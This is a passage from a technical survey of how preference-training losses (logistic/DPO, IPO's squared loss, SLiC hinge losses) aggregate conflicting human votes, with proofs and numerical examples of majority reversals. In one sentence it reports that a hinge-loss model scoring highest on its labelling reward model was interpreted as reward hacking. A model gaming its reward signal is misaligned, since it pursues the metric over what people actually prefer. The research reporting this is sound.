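To see how often this happens, Noothigattu and colleagues sampled datasets on three responses in which majorities prefer a to b, a to c and b to c. They drew each of these three majority shares uniformly between one half and one. The probit loss violated the majority order in 17.8% of the datasets and the logistic loss in 16.6%.

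For balanced data, the Borda result gives the exact rate of majority reversals under the logistic loss. Response b overtakes a when a's margin over b is less than half the amount by which b's margin over c exceeds a's margin over c. If the margins are uniformly distributed, this has probability 1/12. By symmetry, c overtakes b with the same probability, and the two reversals cannot happen together, so the total rate is 1/6. For the exponential loss, the tie equation for three responses gives a rate of 20.1%.

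These rates describe a cube of possible shares, not a real dataset. Some points in the cube could not come from voters with consistent rankings. For example, if everyone prefers a to b and b to c, the voters cannot be evenly split between a and c. Excluding the impossible points raises the logistic rate by about one percentage point. A better guide to practice would be how often real annotators combine a narrow majority on one pair with a lopsided one on another, which the cube does not show.

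An and colleagues simulated larger sets of five, seven and nine responses. When they generated each comparison from one of several hidden contexts with different preferences, a response that beat every other head to head often did not rank first under the logistic loss.

### Results for all convex losses

In machine learning, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan had studied a closely related problem for search engines in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (2010). They measure a ranking by the number of votes it contradicts, weighted by how much each vote matters, and call a loss consistent if minimizing it always gives a ranking that is best by this measure. When the majorities form a single ranking, that ranking is the best one, so a loss that violates pairwise majority consistency is also inconsistent in their sense.

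Their Lemma 10 concerns three items. Let h₁₂ be the weight of the votes for item 1 over item 2, and define h₂₃, h₁₃ and h₃₁ in the same way. There are no votes for 2 over 1 or for 3 over 2, and h₁₃ is greater than h₃₁, so the majority order is 1, 2, 3. The lemma states that no convex φ that is decreasing at zero gives this order if

h₂₃ < h₃₁h₁₂/(h₁₃ + h₁₂),

or if the mirror-image condition h₁₂ < h₃₁h₂₃/(h₁₃ + h₂₃) holds.

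The argument uses the pushes again. Suppose that the rewards did have the order 1, 2, 3. For items 2 and 1, the pushes cancel when

h₁₂ s(r₁ − r₂) = h₂₃ s(r₂ − r₃),

h₁₂ s(r₁ − r₂) + h₁₃ s(r₁ − r₃) = h₃₁ s(r₃ − r₁).

Convexity means the push never grows as the gap grows. Items 1 and 3 are further apart than items 1 and 2, so the left side of the second equation is at most (h₁₂ + h₁₃) s(r₁ − r₂). On the right side, r₃ − r₁ is negative and r₂ − r₃ is positive, so the right side is at least h₃₁ s(r₂ − r₃), which equals (h₃₁h₁₂/h₂₃) s(r₁ − r₂) by the first equation. Together, the bounds give h₂₃ ≥ h₃₁h₁₂/(h₁₃ + h₁₂), which contradicts the condition.

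For example, suppose item 1 beats item 2 by 10 to 0 and item 3 by 40 to 20, and item 2 beats item 3 by 3 to 0. Item 2's three wins over item 3 are below the bound of 20 × 10/50 = 4. The logistic loss gives item 1 a score of 0, item 3 a score of −0.84 and item 2 a score of −1.43, so item 2 comes last although it won every comparison with item 3. Ranking by net wins, which are 30, −7 and −23 for items 1, 2 and 3, gives the majority order.

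Duchi and colleagues prove in Theorem 11 that no convex pairwise loss that is bounded below is consistent, even on data with low noise. They define low noise to mean that whenever item 1 beats item 2 and item 2 beats item 3, item 1's margin over item 3 is at least the sum of the other two margins. The example meets this condition, since 20 is more than 10 + 3. A further theorem covers losses with adjustable margins. Their later paper, *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2013), contrasts these results with two-way classification, where convex losses do work.

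The low-noise failures depend on unequal weights. On balanced data, the low-noise condition implies that the winner of each pairwise majority also has the better record against every third response. The winner then dominates the loser, and the swap argument rules out a reversal under any decreasing loss. The five-voter profile also fails, but it is balanced and far from low-noise, since A's margin over C is 0.2 while the other two margins add up to 1.2. Balancing the data therefore prevents reversals under the low-noise condition but not in profiles like this one.

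Consistent with this, Rajkumar and Agarwal show that both the Borda count and Bradley–Terry maximum likelihood converge to an optimal ranking under a different low-noise condition. All data from a Bradley–Terry model satisfy that condition.

Duchi and colleagues' remedy also yields a Borda-style ranking. They replace φ with a straight line and add a strictly convex penalty on the rewards to keep them finite. A straight line has no even part beyond a constant, so how often a pair is compared affects the rewards only through its votes. The resulting rewards rank items by weighted net wins, whether or not the data are balanced. The method is consistent on acyclic majorities exactly when net wins and majorities agree, which on balanced data is also the condition for the logistic loss.

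Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari prove in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking* that no convex loss, even one that takes whole rankings as input, can always minimize the number of contradicted preferences. In their example, more than two thirds of the feedback states only that item 3 is better than item 1, and the rest ranks the items 1, 2, 3. The two best rankings are 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2. With a convex loss, any mixture of two near-optimal sets of rewards is also near-optimal. Some mixture of rewards for these two rankings makes items 2 and 3 equal, and breaking that tie in favor of 3 gives 3, 2, 1, which is not one of the best rankings.

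The majorities in this example form a cycle, so pairwise majority consistency requires nothing here. The theorem therefore does not show that every convex loss violates a clear majority order. Calauzènes and colleagues leave open whether convex losses can succeed under low noise, and they also suggest turning to non-convex losses.

"Inconsistent" covers ties as well as reversals in both lines of work. In Lemma 10, the correct rewards must be strictly in the order 1, 2, 3, so a tie between items 2 and 3 counts as a failure. Calauzènes and colleagues break ties at random and average the results, so a tie fails unless both ways of breaking it are optimal. When φ is differentiable everywhere, as it is for the logistic, probit and exponential losses, the same equations in Lemma 10 also rule out a tie, so the failure is a true reversal. A loss with a corner, such as the hinge, can fail by a tie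 alone.

### Narrow majorities and strong agreement

Noothigattu and colleagues describe their counterexamples as a trade-off in which the fitted model preserves a strong preference on one pair even if it has to override a majority on another. They do not consider this pathological, and another of their examples makes it look sensible. Two datasets each have a beating c by 6 to 4. In the first, c also beats b by 100 to 1, and in the second, b beats a by 100 to 1. A model fitted to either dataset alone ranks a above c. In the combined data, 200 of the 202 comparisons involving b support the order c, b, a, while 12 of the 20 comparisons between a and c favor a. Fitting the combined data with the probit loss gives c a score 1.97 higher than a's.

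The five-voter profile is a harder case because its majorities do not conflict with one another. B is still a reasonable choice if the developer needs one response that suits everybody fairly well, since nobody ranks it last.

All five voters prefer B to C, but the preference may be slight. Suppose A's three supporters value A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the other two voters value them at 0, 2 and 1. The average values are 6, 1.4 and 0.4, so A is by far the best on average as well as the majority's choice, yet all three losses rank B first. The ballots would be the same if the supporters' values were 3, 2 and 0 and the other two voters' were 0, 10 and 9, but B would then be best on average.

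Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the logistic loss can rank responses differently from their average values even when every pairwise majority agrees with the average-value ranking (Proposition 3.3). They also prove that no deterministic method that uses only anonymous comparisons can always recover the order of average values (Theorem 3.4). However, they show that the logistic loss does rank by average value, under mild conditions, if individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. In the Pell Grant example, the deviations are much larger for responses that mention the grant, so this result does not apply.

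A Borda score is also an average. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it equals a response's average percentile in the voters' own rankings. Moving from the bottom to the top of one voter's list therefore counts the same whether that voter cares a great deal or hardly at all. This limits the influence of a few people with extreme preferences, but it also hides a minority's urgent need.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found a similar compromise between two criteria in an experiment with real data. They trained reward models on a dataset in which half the comparisons favor the more helpful answer and half the more harmless one, and tested them on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of cases, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness half and 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness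 half. They attribute the combined model's result to Borda-style aggregation. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the logistic loss, since any method that pools two conflicting criteria has to compromise between them.

Ranking by Borda score also gives voters a reason to misreport. If A's three supporters in the five-voter profile claim to prefer C to B, the Borda points become 6 for A, 5 for C and 4 for B, and the logistic loss ranks A first. The monotonicity theorem does not prevent this, because it guarantees only that a vote for B over C cannot hurt B, and A's supporters gain by withholding that vote.

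## The squared loss of IPO

IPO uses a squared loss to stop training from pushing two rewards apart without limit when every recorded vote on the pair agrees. The squared loss does prevent this, but it settles disagreements between voters much as the logistic loss does. Unlike the logistic loss, it can also lower a response's reward because that response won comparisons.

### Overfitting to unanimous votes

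When a wins every recorded comparison with b, no finite reward gap minimizes the logistic loss, so DPO drives the probability of b to zero, however strong the regularization towards the reference model. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that small samples often look unanimous when the population is not. If 80% of people prefer a and the developer collects three comparisons, all three go to a 51% of the time. DPO then removes b, although one person in five prefers it. Ordinary RLHF is less affected because, in practice, its reward model underfits unanimous comparisons.

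In one experiment, each pair of the responses a, b and c was compared once. Response a beat b and c, and b beat c. DPO put all the probability on a at every regularization strength tested, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when regularization was strong. The experiments also showed that DPO gives no probability to a response that never wins. This problem is more common, because many responses will never win when a dataset is small and there are many possible responses.

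Azar and colleagues trace the problem to log-odds. They define a family of objectives that reward a policy for the average of Ψ(w(a,b)), where a comes from the policy, b comes from a fixed distribution μ, and Ψ is some increasing function. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO and RLHF both correspond to Ψ(w) = log(w/(1 − w)). On this scale, raising a share from 50% to 60% is worth as much as raising it from 99% to 99.33%, and a share of 100% is worth infinitely much. IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(w) = w, which gives the objective

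maximize E[w(a,b)] − τ KL(π, π_ref), with a drawn from π and b from μ.

The first term is the policy's expected win rate against μ. The second is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, with strength τ. The win rate W_a of a response a is the average of w(a,x) over responses x drawn from μ, with w(a,a) = 1/2. The best policy chooses a with probability proportional to π_ref(a) · exp(W_a/τ).

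Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the penalty always has some effect. If there are two responses, μ and the reference model are uniform, and everybody prefers a, the win rate is 3/4 for a and 1/4 for the other response. The probability of a under IPO is 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1, while under DPO it is 100% in both cases.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses an online version of IPO and credits the method with modelling non-transitive preferences and preventing over-optimization. The first claim needs a qualification. IPO does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, and its formula applies to any comparison shares, including cyclic ones. But Azar and colleagues note that the objective is the same as RLHF with the reward W_a, so each response still gets a single number. If three equally sampled responses beat each other 60–40 in a cycle, all three have a win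 rate of one half, and IPO ties them.

### From win rates to a squared loss

A developer observes votes, not win rates, so Azar and colleagues had to turn the objective into a loss on individual comparisons. Let h(a,b) be the log-ratio of a minus the log-ratio of b, where a response's log-ratio is log(π(a)/π_ref(a)). The formula for the best policy implies that

h(a,b) = (W_a − W_b)/τ

for every pair. One could therefore find the policy by minimizing the average squared difference between the two sides, if the win rates were known.

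The next step replaces W_a − W_b with the vote, which is 1 if the voter prefers a and 0 otherwise. Azar and colleagues prove in Proposition 3 that the two objectives differ only by a constant, even though the vote on a single pair averages w(a,b), which is generally not W_a − W_b. Since h is a difference between a term for a and a term for b, expanding the square leaves each response's log-ratio multiplied only by its average result. The proof depends on a's opponents being independent draws from μ, which makes a's average result W_a.

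Finally, each comparison enters the loss twice, once with the winner first and a target of 1/τ, and once with the loser first and a target of 0. The sum of the two squares is smallest when h, taken from winner to loser, is halfway between the targets. Up to constants, the loss on one comparison is

(h − 1/(2τ))².

Multiplying the log-ratios by 2τ turns them into rewards with a target gap of 1 and gives the loss (t − 1)².

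### The Borda order on balanced data

If a share w of voters prefers a to b and the reward gap is t, the average loss on the pair is

w(t − 1)² + (1 − w)(t + 1)² = (t − (2w − 1))² + a constant.

IPO thus fits each gap to a's majority margin, 2w − 1, by least squares. On balanced data, the derivative with respect to r_a is zero when the gaps between a and all its rivals add up to the corresponding margins. If there are m responses and their rewards sum to zero, those gaps add up to m · r_a, and so

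r_a = (1/m) Σ (2w(a,x) − 1), summed over the other responses x.

The sum is (m − 1)(2B_a − 1), where B_a is the Borda score of a, so the rewards follow the Borda order. This agrees with the squared loss having a linear odd part, −2t.

The result is older than IPO. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, showed that least-squares scores reproduce the Borda count when the data are complete, balanced and binary. They proposed the method for incomplete, unbalanced and non-binary data, such as Netflix ratings, where more than 99% of the possible ratings are missing.

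In the five-voter profile, the rewards are 0.133 for A, 0.267 for B and −0.400 for C, so B ranks first even though three of the five voters prefer A to B.

| Pair | Majority margin | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.2 | −0.133 |
| A over C | 0.2 | 0.533 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.667 |

The fitted gaps from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A must add up to zero, because every reward appears once with each sign. The margins add up to 0.2 + 1 − 0.2 = 1. Least squares spreads this discrepancy evenly over the three pairs by subtracting 1/3 from each margin, which is more than A's margin of 0.2 over B.

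The same calculation gives the reversal threshold. In the two-ranking profile, A's margins over B and over C are both 2p − 1. They cancel in the sum around the cycle, so the discrepancy is 1 for every p. The fitted gap between A and B is therefore 2p − 1 − 1/3, which is positive when p exceeds 2/3.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish this numerical inconsistency from a cycle of majorities. The five-voter profile has no majority cycle, but its margins are inconsistent in this way, and the part of the margins that no set of rewards can fit accounts for 31% of their sum of squares. They recommend reporting this residual as a check on how far to trust the ranking, but IPO, like the other losses, returns only the rewards.

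Changing τ rescales all the log-ratios equally, so it cannot change their order. With a uniform reference model and τ = 1, IPO gives B a probability of 38%, A 35% and C 27%. At τ = 0.1, B gets 65%, A 33% and C 2%. Weaker regularization therefore increases the probability of B, even though the majority prefers A to B.

One example in the IPO paper has four responses. The fourth beats each of the others with a share of 75%, while the first beats the second with 99% but loses to the other two. The fourth has a Borda score of 0.75 and the first 0.50, so on balanced data the exact minima of DPO's logistic loss and IPO's squared loss both rank the fourth response first. Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1, DPO picked the first response and IPO the fourth. This difference must come from something other than how the two losses aggregate votes, such as the sampling of pairs or incomplete training.

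### Win rates against a sampling distribution

Developers rarely compare all responses equally often. If both responses in each comparison are drawn independently from a distribution μ, the condition for r_a is the same as before except that each rival x has weight μ(x). The solution is r_a = 2W_a − 1, up to a constant shared by all responses, where W_a, the win rate of a against μ, replaces the Borda score. Tang and colleagues state this result, as does *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026). The distribution μ may be the reference model, as in the version of IPO that *Explicit Preference Optimization* describes, or the model currently being trained.

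The logistic loss gives the same order. When it has a finite minimum, each response's implied win rate against μ equals its actual one:

Σ μ(x) σ(r_a − r_x) = W_a, where σ is the logistic function.

The left side increases with r_a and is the same function for every response, so a higher win rate always means a higher reward. Under independent sampling with free rewards, switching from DPO to IPO therefore changes the sizes of the reward gaps but never the ranking.

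The squared loss therefore preserves unanimous preferences, as the logistic loss does. If every voter prefers a to b, the comparisons between a and b alone put a ahead by μ(a) + μ(b), on a scale where the target is 1, and comparisons with other responses can only widen the gap. The guaranteed gap is small when both responses are rare. If each makes up 1% of the sample, the gap could be as small as 0.02.

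The guarantee also concerns the log-ratio, not the trained model's own probabilities. Chen, Malladi and colleagues note that IPO trains toward a fixed margin over the reference model, so the margin must be large enough to overcome the reference model's bias on every pair. For example, the reference model might give b ten times the probability of a. Even if IPO fits the comparison perfectly, a then becomes the more probable response only when 1/(2τ) exceeds log 10, or τ is below about 0.22.

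Majorities have no such protection. In the two-ranking profile, the difference between the win rates of A and B is

W_A − W_B = p − 1/2 − μ(C)/2,

so the reversal threshold is (1 + μ(C))/2. Uniform sampling gives 2/3 again. If C makes up only 5% of the sample, A needs a majority of just 52.5%, but if C makes up 80%, A needs 90%. The response that nobody ranks first thus determines how large a majority A needs to beat B. In the five-voter profile, A comes first only if C's share of the sample is below one fifth.

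Chen, He and colleagues prove in Proposition 4 that no fixed μ solves the problem. For any μ that includes every response, they construct vote shares for which IPO does not rank the Condorcet winner (the response that beats every other head to head) first. Their construction resembles the two-ranking profile. With uniform sampling, the first response beats each of the others with 58.3% of the votes, and the second beats the third with 91.7%.

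Choosing μ after seeing the preferences works better. If nearly all of the sample is the Condorcet winner, its win rate is close to one half and every other response's is lower, so the Condorcet winner ranks first (Theorem 5). The developer would first have to learn which response is the Condorcet winner, and Chen, He and colleagues leave how to do so to future work.

Whoever chooses μ can manipulate the result. Suppose the best response beats all the others narrowly, while every other response beats those below it almost unanimously. If most of the sample is the worst response, the middle responses win nearly all their comparisons and the best one wins only slightly more than half. Chen, He and colleagues show that with pairwise shares like these, different choices of μ can put the best response in any position except last (Proposition 6).

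They also prove that for some majority orders, no μ reproduces the whole ranking. The following four responses, with majority order a, b, c, d, are an example.

| Winner | Against b | Against c | Against d |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 55% | 70% | 60% |
| b | – | 80% | 70% |
| c | – | – | 60% |

IPO ranks a above b only if a and b together make up more than two thirds of the sample, because b does better than a against both c and d. It ranks c above d only if a and b together make up less than half, because d does better than c against both a and b. So no sample leads IPO to rank both a above b and c above d.

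If the preferences are strongly transitive, IPO gives the majority order under every μ (Theorem 8), so these reversals cannot occur. Strong transitivity means that whenever the majority order is a, b, c, the share preferring a to c is at least as large as the share preferring a to b and the share preferring b to c. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models both have this property, but the five-voter profile does not, because 60% prefer A to C while 100% prefer B to C.

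It is hard to tell how often real preferences are strongly transitive. For their experiments, Chen, He and colleagues built preferences over sets of four responses from the HelpSteer dataset. They turned human ratings into shares with the logistic function, choosing a rating criterion at random for each pair. They kept 4,924 strongly transitive cases and 118 with cycles. Neither group includes cases that have a clear majority order but lack strong transitivity, where IPO might reverse a majority.

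When a developer repeatedly collects comparisons on the latest model's responses, each round of training changes μ for the next, which can undo a reversal. In the five-voter profile with τ = 0.1, training with uniform sampling gives C a probability of 2%. If the next round samples from that model and keeps the uniform reference model, C is sampled too rarely to keep B ahead of A, and IPO gives A 70%, B 29% and C 1%.

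Repetition can also make the policy oscillate when majority preferences form a cycle, as Chen, He and colleagues show. Suppose three responses each beat the next 60–40 in a cycle, the reference model is fixed and uniform, and all comparisons are drawn from the latest policy. The policy then oscillates when τ is below about 0.058. When preferences are strongly transitive and each response does strictly better than the next against at least one rival, the order is stable but the probabilities become more and more concentrated. If the developer also replaces the reference model with the latest policy each round, the top response eventually gets all the probability.

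### Wins that lower a reward

IPO's loss is not equivalent to its win-rate objective when the two responses in a comparison are not independent draws. Some responses are then compared mostly with weak responses and others mostly with strong ones. In this case, the squared loss can reverse a preference even though no recorded comparison contradicts it.

Consider a dataset with these results:

- A beats X 100 times.
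- A beats Y 10 times.
- B beats Y 10 times.
- Y beats X 10 times.
- A beats B once.

The 131 comparisons contain no disagreement, since a single voter with the ranking A, B, Y, X could have made them all. The comparisons cannot be typical of independent draws, because A and B were compared with Y equally often, while A was compared with X 100 times and B never was.

Setting the derivatives of the squared loss to zero gives a simple rule: each response's reward is the average, over its comparisons, of the opponent's reward plus 1 for a win or minus 1 for a loss. With X's reward fixed at 0 and a, b and y for the other three, the rule gives three linear equations:

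111a = 100(0 + 1) + 10(y + 1) + (b + 1)

11b = 10(y + 1) + (a − 1)

30y = 10(0 + 1) + 10(a − 1) + 10(b − 1)

The solution is a = 1.054, b = 1.335 and y = 0.463. B ranks above A, although A won their only comparison and has at least as good a record against each of the others.

A's reward is low because 100 of its 111 comparisons were against X. Under the squared loss, each of those wins is evidence that A is exactly 1 better than X. B's wins were against Y, which is better than X, so they imply a higher reward. The single comparison of A with B has too little weight to correct this.

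In this dataset A dominates B, and under a decreasing loss exchanging their rewards would lower the total. Here it has the opposite effect.

| Comparison | Fitted gap | Squared loss | Squared loss after exchanging A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over X (100) | 1.054 | 0.29 | 11.20 |
| A over Y (10) | 0.591 | 1.67 | 0.16 |
| B over Y (10) | 0.872 | 0.16 | 1.67 |
| Y over X (10) | 0.463 | 2.89 | 2.89 |
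| A over B (1) | −0.281 | 1.64 | 0.52 |
| Total | | 6.65 | 16.44 |

Almost the entire increase comes from A's wins over X. After the exchange, A's reward is 1.335 above X's, and the squared loss penalizes the excess over 1 as much as a shortfall of the same size. Under a decreasing loss, raising the winner's reward never increases the loss on a win. The hinge loss, for example, is zero when X, Y, B and A have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and any rewards with zero hinge loss must put A above B.

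Three wins of A over X are enough to put B ahead if the other counts stay the same, though 100 wins make the effect larger. If A and B are compared four times instead of once, A ranks first again, even with all 100 wins over X. The risk of a reversal is therefore greatest for pairs that annotators seldom compare directly. Changing τ does not prevent the reversal, because it multiplies all the rewards by the same factor.

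Under the logistic loss, uneven sampling can cause such a reversal only if B has more wins or fewer losses than A against some third response, which is not the case here.

Statisticians who rank players in incomplete tournaments have known of the problem for some time. In *Preference fusion when the number of alternatives exceeds two*, Chebotarev and Shamis study the same least-squares method, which they credit to Smith and Gulliksen. Their axiom of self-consistent monotonicity requires i to score higher than j if i has results at least as good as j's against opponents at least as strong, and also has an extra win. Least squares violates this axiom (Proposition 10), while the Bradley–Terry method satisfies it.

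Four comparisons are enough to show the failure. Suppose A and B each beat Y once and Y beats X once. Least squares gives X, Y, A and B rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 2. If A then also beats X, the rewards become 0 for X, 0.67 for Y, 1.33 for A and 1.67 for B, so the extra win drops A from a tie with B to below B. Chebotarev and Shamis explain that least squares treats every win as equally decisive. If A beats Y and Y beats X, A should beat X by more than one unit, so a win recorded as exactly one unit counts against A. This reasoning can be sensible for numerical data, such as the number of goals in each match, but a vote for A over X doesn't include a margin.

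They recommend a method that does satisfy the axiom and amounts to least squares with a heavy penalty on the squared scores. As the penalty grows, the ranking approaches a ranking by net wins.

A smaller change is to remove the penalty on gaps above 1, as the truncated squared loss does. Tang and colleagues list this loss as an option that no existing preference-training method uses. It fits the 131 comparisons with zero loss and puts A above B. It also keeps some of IPO's protection against overfitting, because it stops pushing two rewards apart once their gap reaches 1, although it no longer pulls larger gaps back. Truncation does not help with majority reversals. In the five-voter profile, every fitted gap is below 1, so the rewards are unchanged, with B first, and the reversal threshold is still 2/3.

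## Hinge losses and SLiC

Like the truncated squared loss, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − t) stops pushing two rewards apart once their gap reaches 1. Below that gap the loss is linear, so each vote has the same effect however wrong the rewards are. This makes ties common. When three responses have a clear majority order and the data are balanced, the hinge loss sometimes ties two of them but never reverses a majority, although it can reverse one when there are six responses.

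### The SLiC-HF loss

Sequence likelihood calibration first trained language models to give more probability to outputs that resembled a reference text. *SLiC-HF* replaced resemblance with human preference. If y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss is

max(0, δ − log π(y⁺) + log π(y⁻)) − λ log π(y_ref).

The hinge reaches zero when the preferred response is e^δ times as probable as the other, which is 2.7 times at the margin δ = 1 used in the experiments. The second term is a regularizer with weight λ that raises the probability of a target text y_ref. The target is either the reference output from the earlier fine-tuning data or the best of several candidates the model generated. The choice made little difference on a summarization task, where a ranking model ranked the trained model's summaries above the human references 86.2% of the time with the first target and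 85.5% with the second.

The comparisons can also come from two sources. The direct version trains on the human votes. In the other version, the fine-tuned model writes eight candidate summaries for each text, and a ranking model trained on human votes compares them in a knockout tournament, which gives seven comparisons. Each candidate loses at most once, so the seven results cannot contradict one another, and with free rewards the hinge loss can satisfy all of them. The ranking model has already resolved any disagreement between people, so the results below matter mainly for the direct version.

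SLiC-HF needs about a quarter of the memory that RLHF needs for model weights. Raters preferred the summaries of a 770-million-parameter SLiC-HF model to those of a 6-billion-parameter RLHF model by 66% to 34%.

### When the regularizer outweighs a unanimous vote

The swap argument shows that the hinge loss alone cannot reverse a unanimous preference on balanced data. The regularizer can cause a reversal because it depends on which response is the target.

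Suppose only two responses are possible, every voter prefers a, and every target text is b. Let π be the probability of a. Raising the log-odds of a lowers the hinge term at a rate of 1 and raises the regularizer at a rate of λπ. These rates are equal at π = 1/λ, which minimizes the loss unless the hinge term reaches zero first. With δ = 1, π is therefore 73% for any λ up to 1.37 and 1/λ for larger λ. Once λ exceeds 2, a is less probable than b even though every voter prefers a, and at λ = 4 its probability is 25%.

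Even when b makes up only 90% of the targets and a makes up the rest, a becomes the less probable response once λ exceeds 2.5. Using the best-ranked candidate as the target avoids the conflict if the ranking model also prefers a.

The regularizer may be unnecessary in practice. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) dropped it in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* because it did not significantly improve their results.

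### Two losses called SLiC

Liu and colleagues also introduced the log-ratio version, max(0, 1 − γh), where h is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and γ sets the scale.

The two versions give different guarantees. Suppose again that everyone prefers a to b but the reference model gives b ten times the probability of a. The hinge on log-probabilities reaches zero only once a is e^δ times as probable as b, regardless of the reference model. The hinge on log-ratios reaches zero once training has multiplied the probability ratio of a to b by e^(1/γ), which makes a more probable than b only if γ is below 0.43. The value of 0.05 that Liu and colleagues used is far below that limit, though in practice training may stop before the loss reaches zero.

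Later work uses the same name for both losses. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the log-ratio formula as SLiC-HF and shows how to select it with the "hinge" option in TRL, an open-source training library. A result about "SLiC" may therefore concern either loss.

Liu and colleagues compared both versions with the logistic loss on Reddit summaries. When they sampled pairs with their own method, a language-model judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the reference summaries 71.9% of the time for the logistic loss, 70.8% for the hinge on log-ratios and 69.3% for the hinge on log-probabilities. The hinge on log-probabilities scored highest on the reward model that had labelled the training pairs, which Liu and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. Human raters found no clear difference between the logistic loss and the hinge on log-ratios. A single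 model labelled every training pair, so the results give little evidence about how the losses would resolve disagreement between people.

### Solutions in whole margins

With free rewards, minimizing the hinge loss is a linear program. Give each ordered pair a variable ξ(a,b) for the loss on a vote for a over b, and minimize

Σ w(a,b) ξ(a,b), subject to ξ(a,b) ≥ 0 and ξ(a,b) ≥ 1 − (r_a − r_b).

Some optimal solution always has gaps that are whole numbers. To see why, we can start from any optimum, group the responses by the fractional part of their rewards, and shift all the rewards in one group by the same amount. The loss on a vote changes slope only at a gap of exactly 1, and no gap between this group and the others is a whole number. The total loss therefore changes at a constant rate until the group's fractional part matches another's. That rate must be zero at an optimum, since otherwise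 shifting in one direction would lower the loss. The shift therefore leaves the loss unchanged and merges the two groups. Repeating it leaves a single group, in which all the gaps are whole numbers.

Network scientists call the same problem minimizing "agony". In *Tiers for peers*, Tatti (2019) looks for hierarchies in networks, for example from who emails whom in a company. Each link that points the wrong way has a penalty of 1 plus the number of tiers it climbs, so a link between two members of the same tier has a penalty of 1. This is the hinge loss, with links as votes and tiers as rewards. Tatti proves that an optimal solution with whole-number tiers exists and that an efficient algorithm finds it. The problem would be NP-hard if every wrong-way link had the same penalty, however many tiers it climbed.

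To minimize the hinge loss, we therefore need only compare whole-number rewards. If a share w of voters prefers a to b, the loss on the pair is 1 when their rewards are equal, and (1 − w)(1 + k) when a's reward is k margins higher, for k ≥ 1. For a 60–40 majority preferring a, the loss is 1.0 at a tie, 0.8 at one margin, 1.2 at two and 1.6 at three. If the minority's choice is one margin higher, the loss is 1.2.

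### A tie in the five-voter profile

In the five-voter profile, the hinge loss ties A and B and puts C one margin lower.

| Pair | A and B tie, C one lower | A, B, C one margin apart | B, A, C one margin apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| A against C | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| B against C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Moving A up from the tie reduces the loss on its comparison with B by 0.2, but adds 0.4 to the loss on its comparison with C because two of the five voters prefer C to A. Moving B up does not reduce the loss, since all five votes for B over C already have zero loss.

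When a share p of voters have the first ranking, the hinge loss is 3 − 2p for the tie, 5 − 5p for the majority order, and 2 for putting B first. The majority order has the lowest loss when p exceeds 2/3, which is the same reversal threshold as for the logistic and squared losses. For every p between 1/2 and 2/3, the hinge loss ties A and B, whereas the other two losses put B first.

If SLiC trained on these votes with δ = 1 and no regularizer, it would give A and B a probability of 42% each and C 16%. A larger δ would lower C's probability but leave A and B equal. With the hinge on log-ratios, A and B would keep their ratio from the reference model, so that model would determine which was more probable.

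### Why three responses never give a reversal

The same holds for any three responses a, b and c if the data are balanced and majorities prefer a to b, b to c and a to c. Let u = w(b,a), v = w(c,b) and z = w(c,a) be the minority shares, all below one half.

We only need to check rewards that are whole numbers of margins. If an optimum had b above a by a fraction of a margin, we could raise b's group until the gap was a whole number of margins, with b still above a. We can also assume that neighbouring levels are at most one margin apart, because narrowing a wider gap to one margin never raises the loss. That leaves thirteen possible orders, counting ties, and nine of them contain a reversal. Each of these nine has a higher loss than some other order.

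| Order with a reversal | Better order | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| b, a, c | a and b tied, then c | 1 − 2u + v |
| b, then a and c tied | a and b tied, then c | 2(1 − u − z) |
| b and c tied, then a | all tied | 2(1 − u − z) |
| b, c, a | b, then a and c tied | 2 − u − 2z |
| c, b, a | all tied | 4 − 2u − 2v − 3z |

Every saving is positive because u, v and z are below one half. The other four orders come from the first four rows by exchanging a and c and reversing the order.

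The orders without a reversal have these losses:

- a, b, c: 2u + 2v + 3z
- a and b tied, then c: 1 + 2v + 2z
- a, then b and c tied: 1 + 2u + 2z
- all tied: 3

The hinge loss gives the strict majority order when 2u + z and 2v + z are both below 1. Otherwise it ties only the neighbouring pair with the narrower majority.

Such ties are frequent. If the three majority shares are uniformly distributed between one half and one, as in Noothigattu and colleagues' simulation, the hinge loss never reverses a pair, but it ties a pair in 5/12 of cases, or about 42%. The logistic loss reverses a pair in 1/6 of cases.

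### A reversal with six responses

With more responses, ties can force a reversal. Suppose three voters rank the responses D, E, A, B, F, G and two rank them B, D, E, F, G, A. The majority order is the first ranking, and three of the five voters prefer A to B.

The hinge loss is smallest when D has a reward of 3, E and B have 2, A and F have 1, and G has 0, which puts B a full margin above A. The table compares this optimum with two alternatives. The first has the lowest loss of all solutions that do not put B above A, with rewards of 4 for D, 3 for E, 2 for A and B, 1 for F and 0 for G. The second is the majority order, with neighbours one margin apart. Voters are split on only five pairs, and the other ten have zero loss in all three solutions.

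| Pair (3 votes to 2) | Optimum | Best without reversing A and B | Majority order, evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| D over B | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| E over B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| A over B | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| A over F | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| A over G | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
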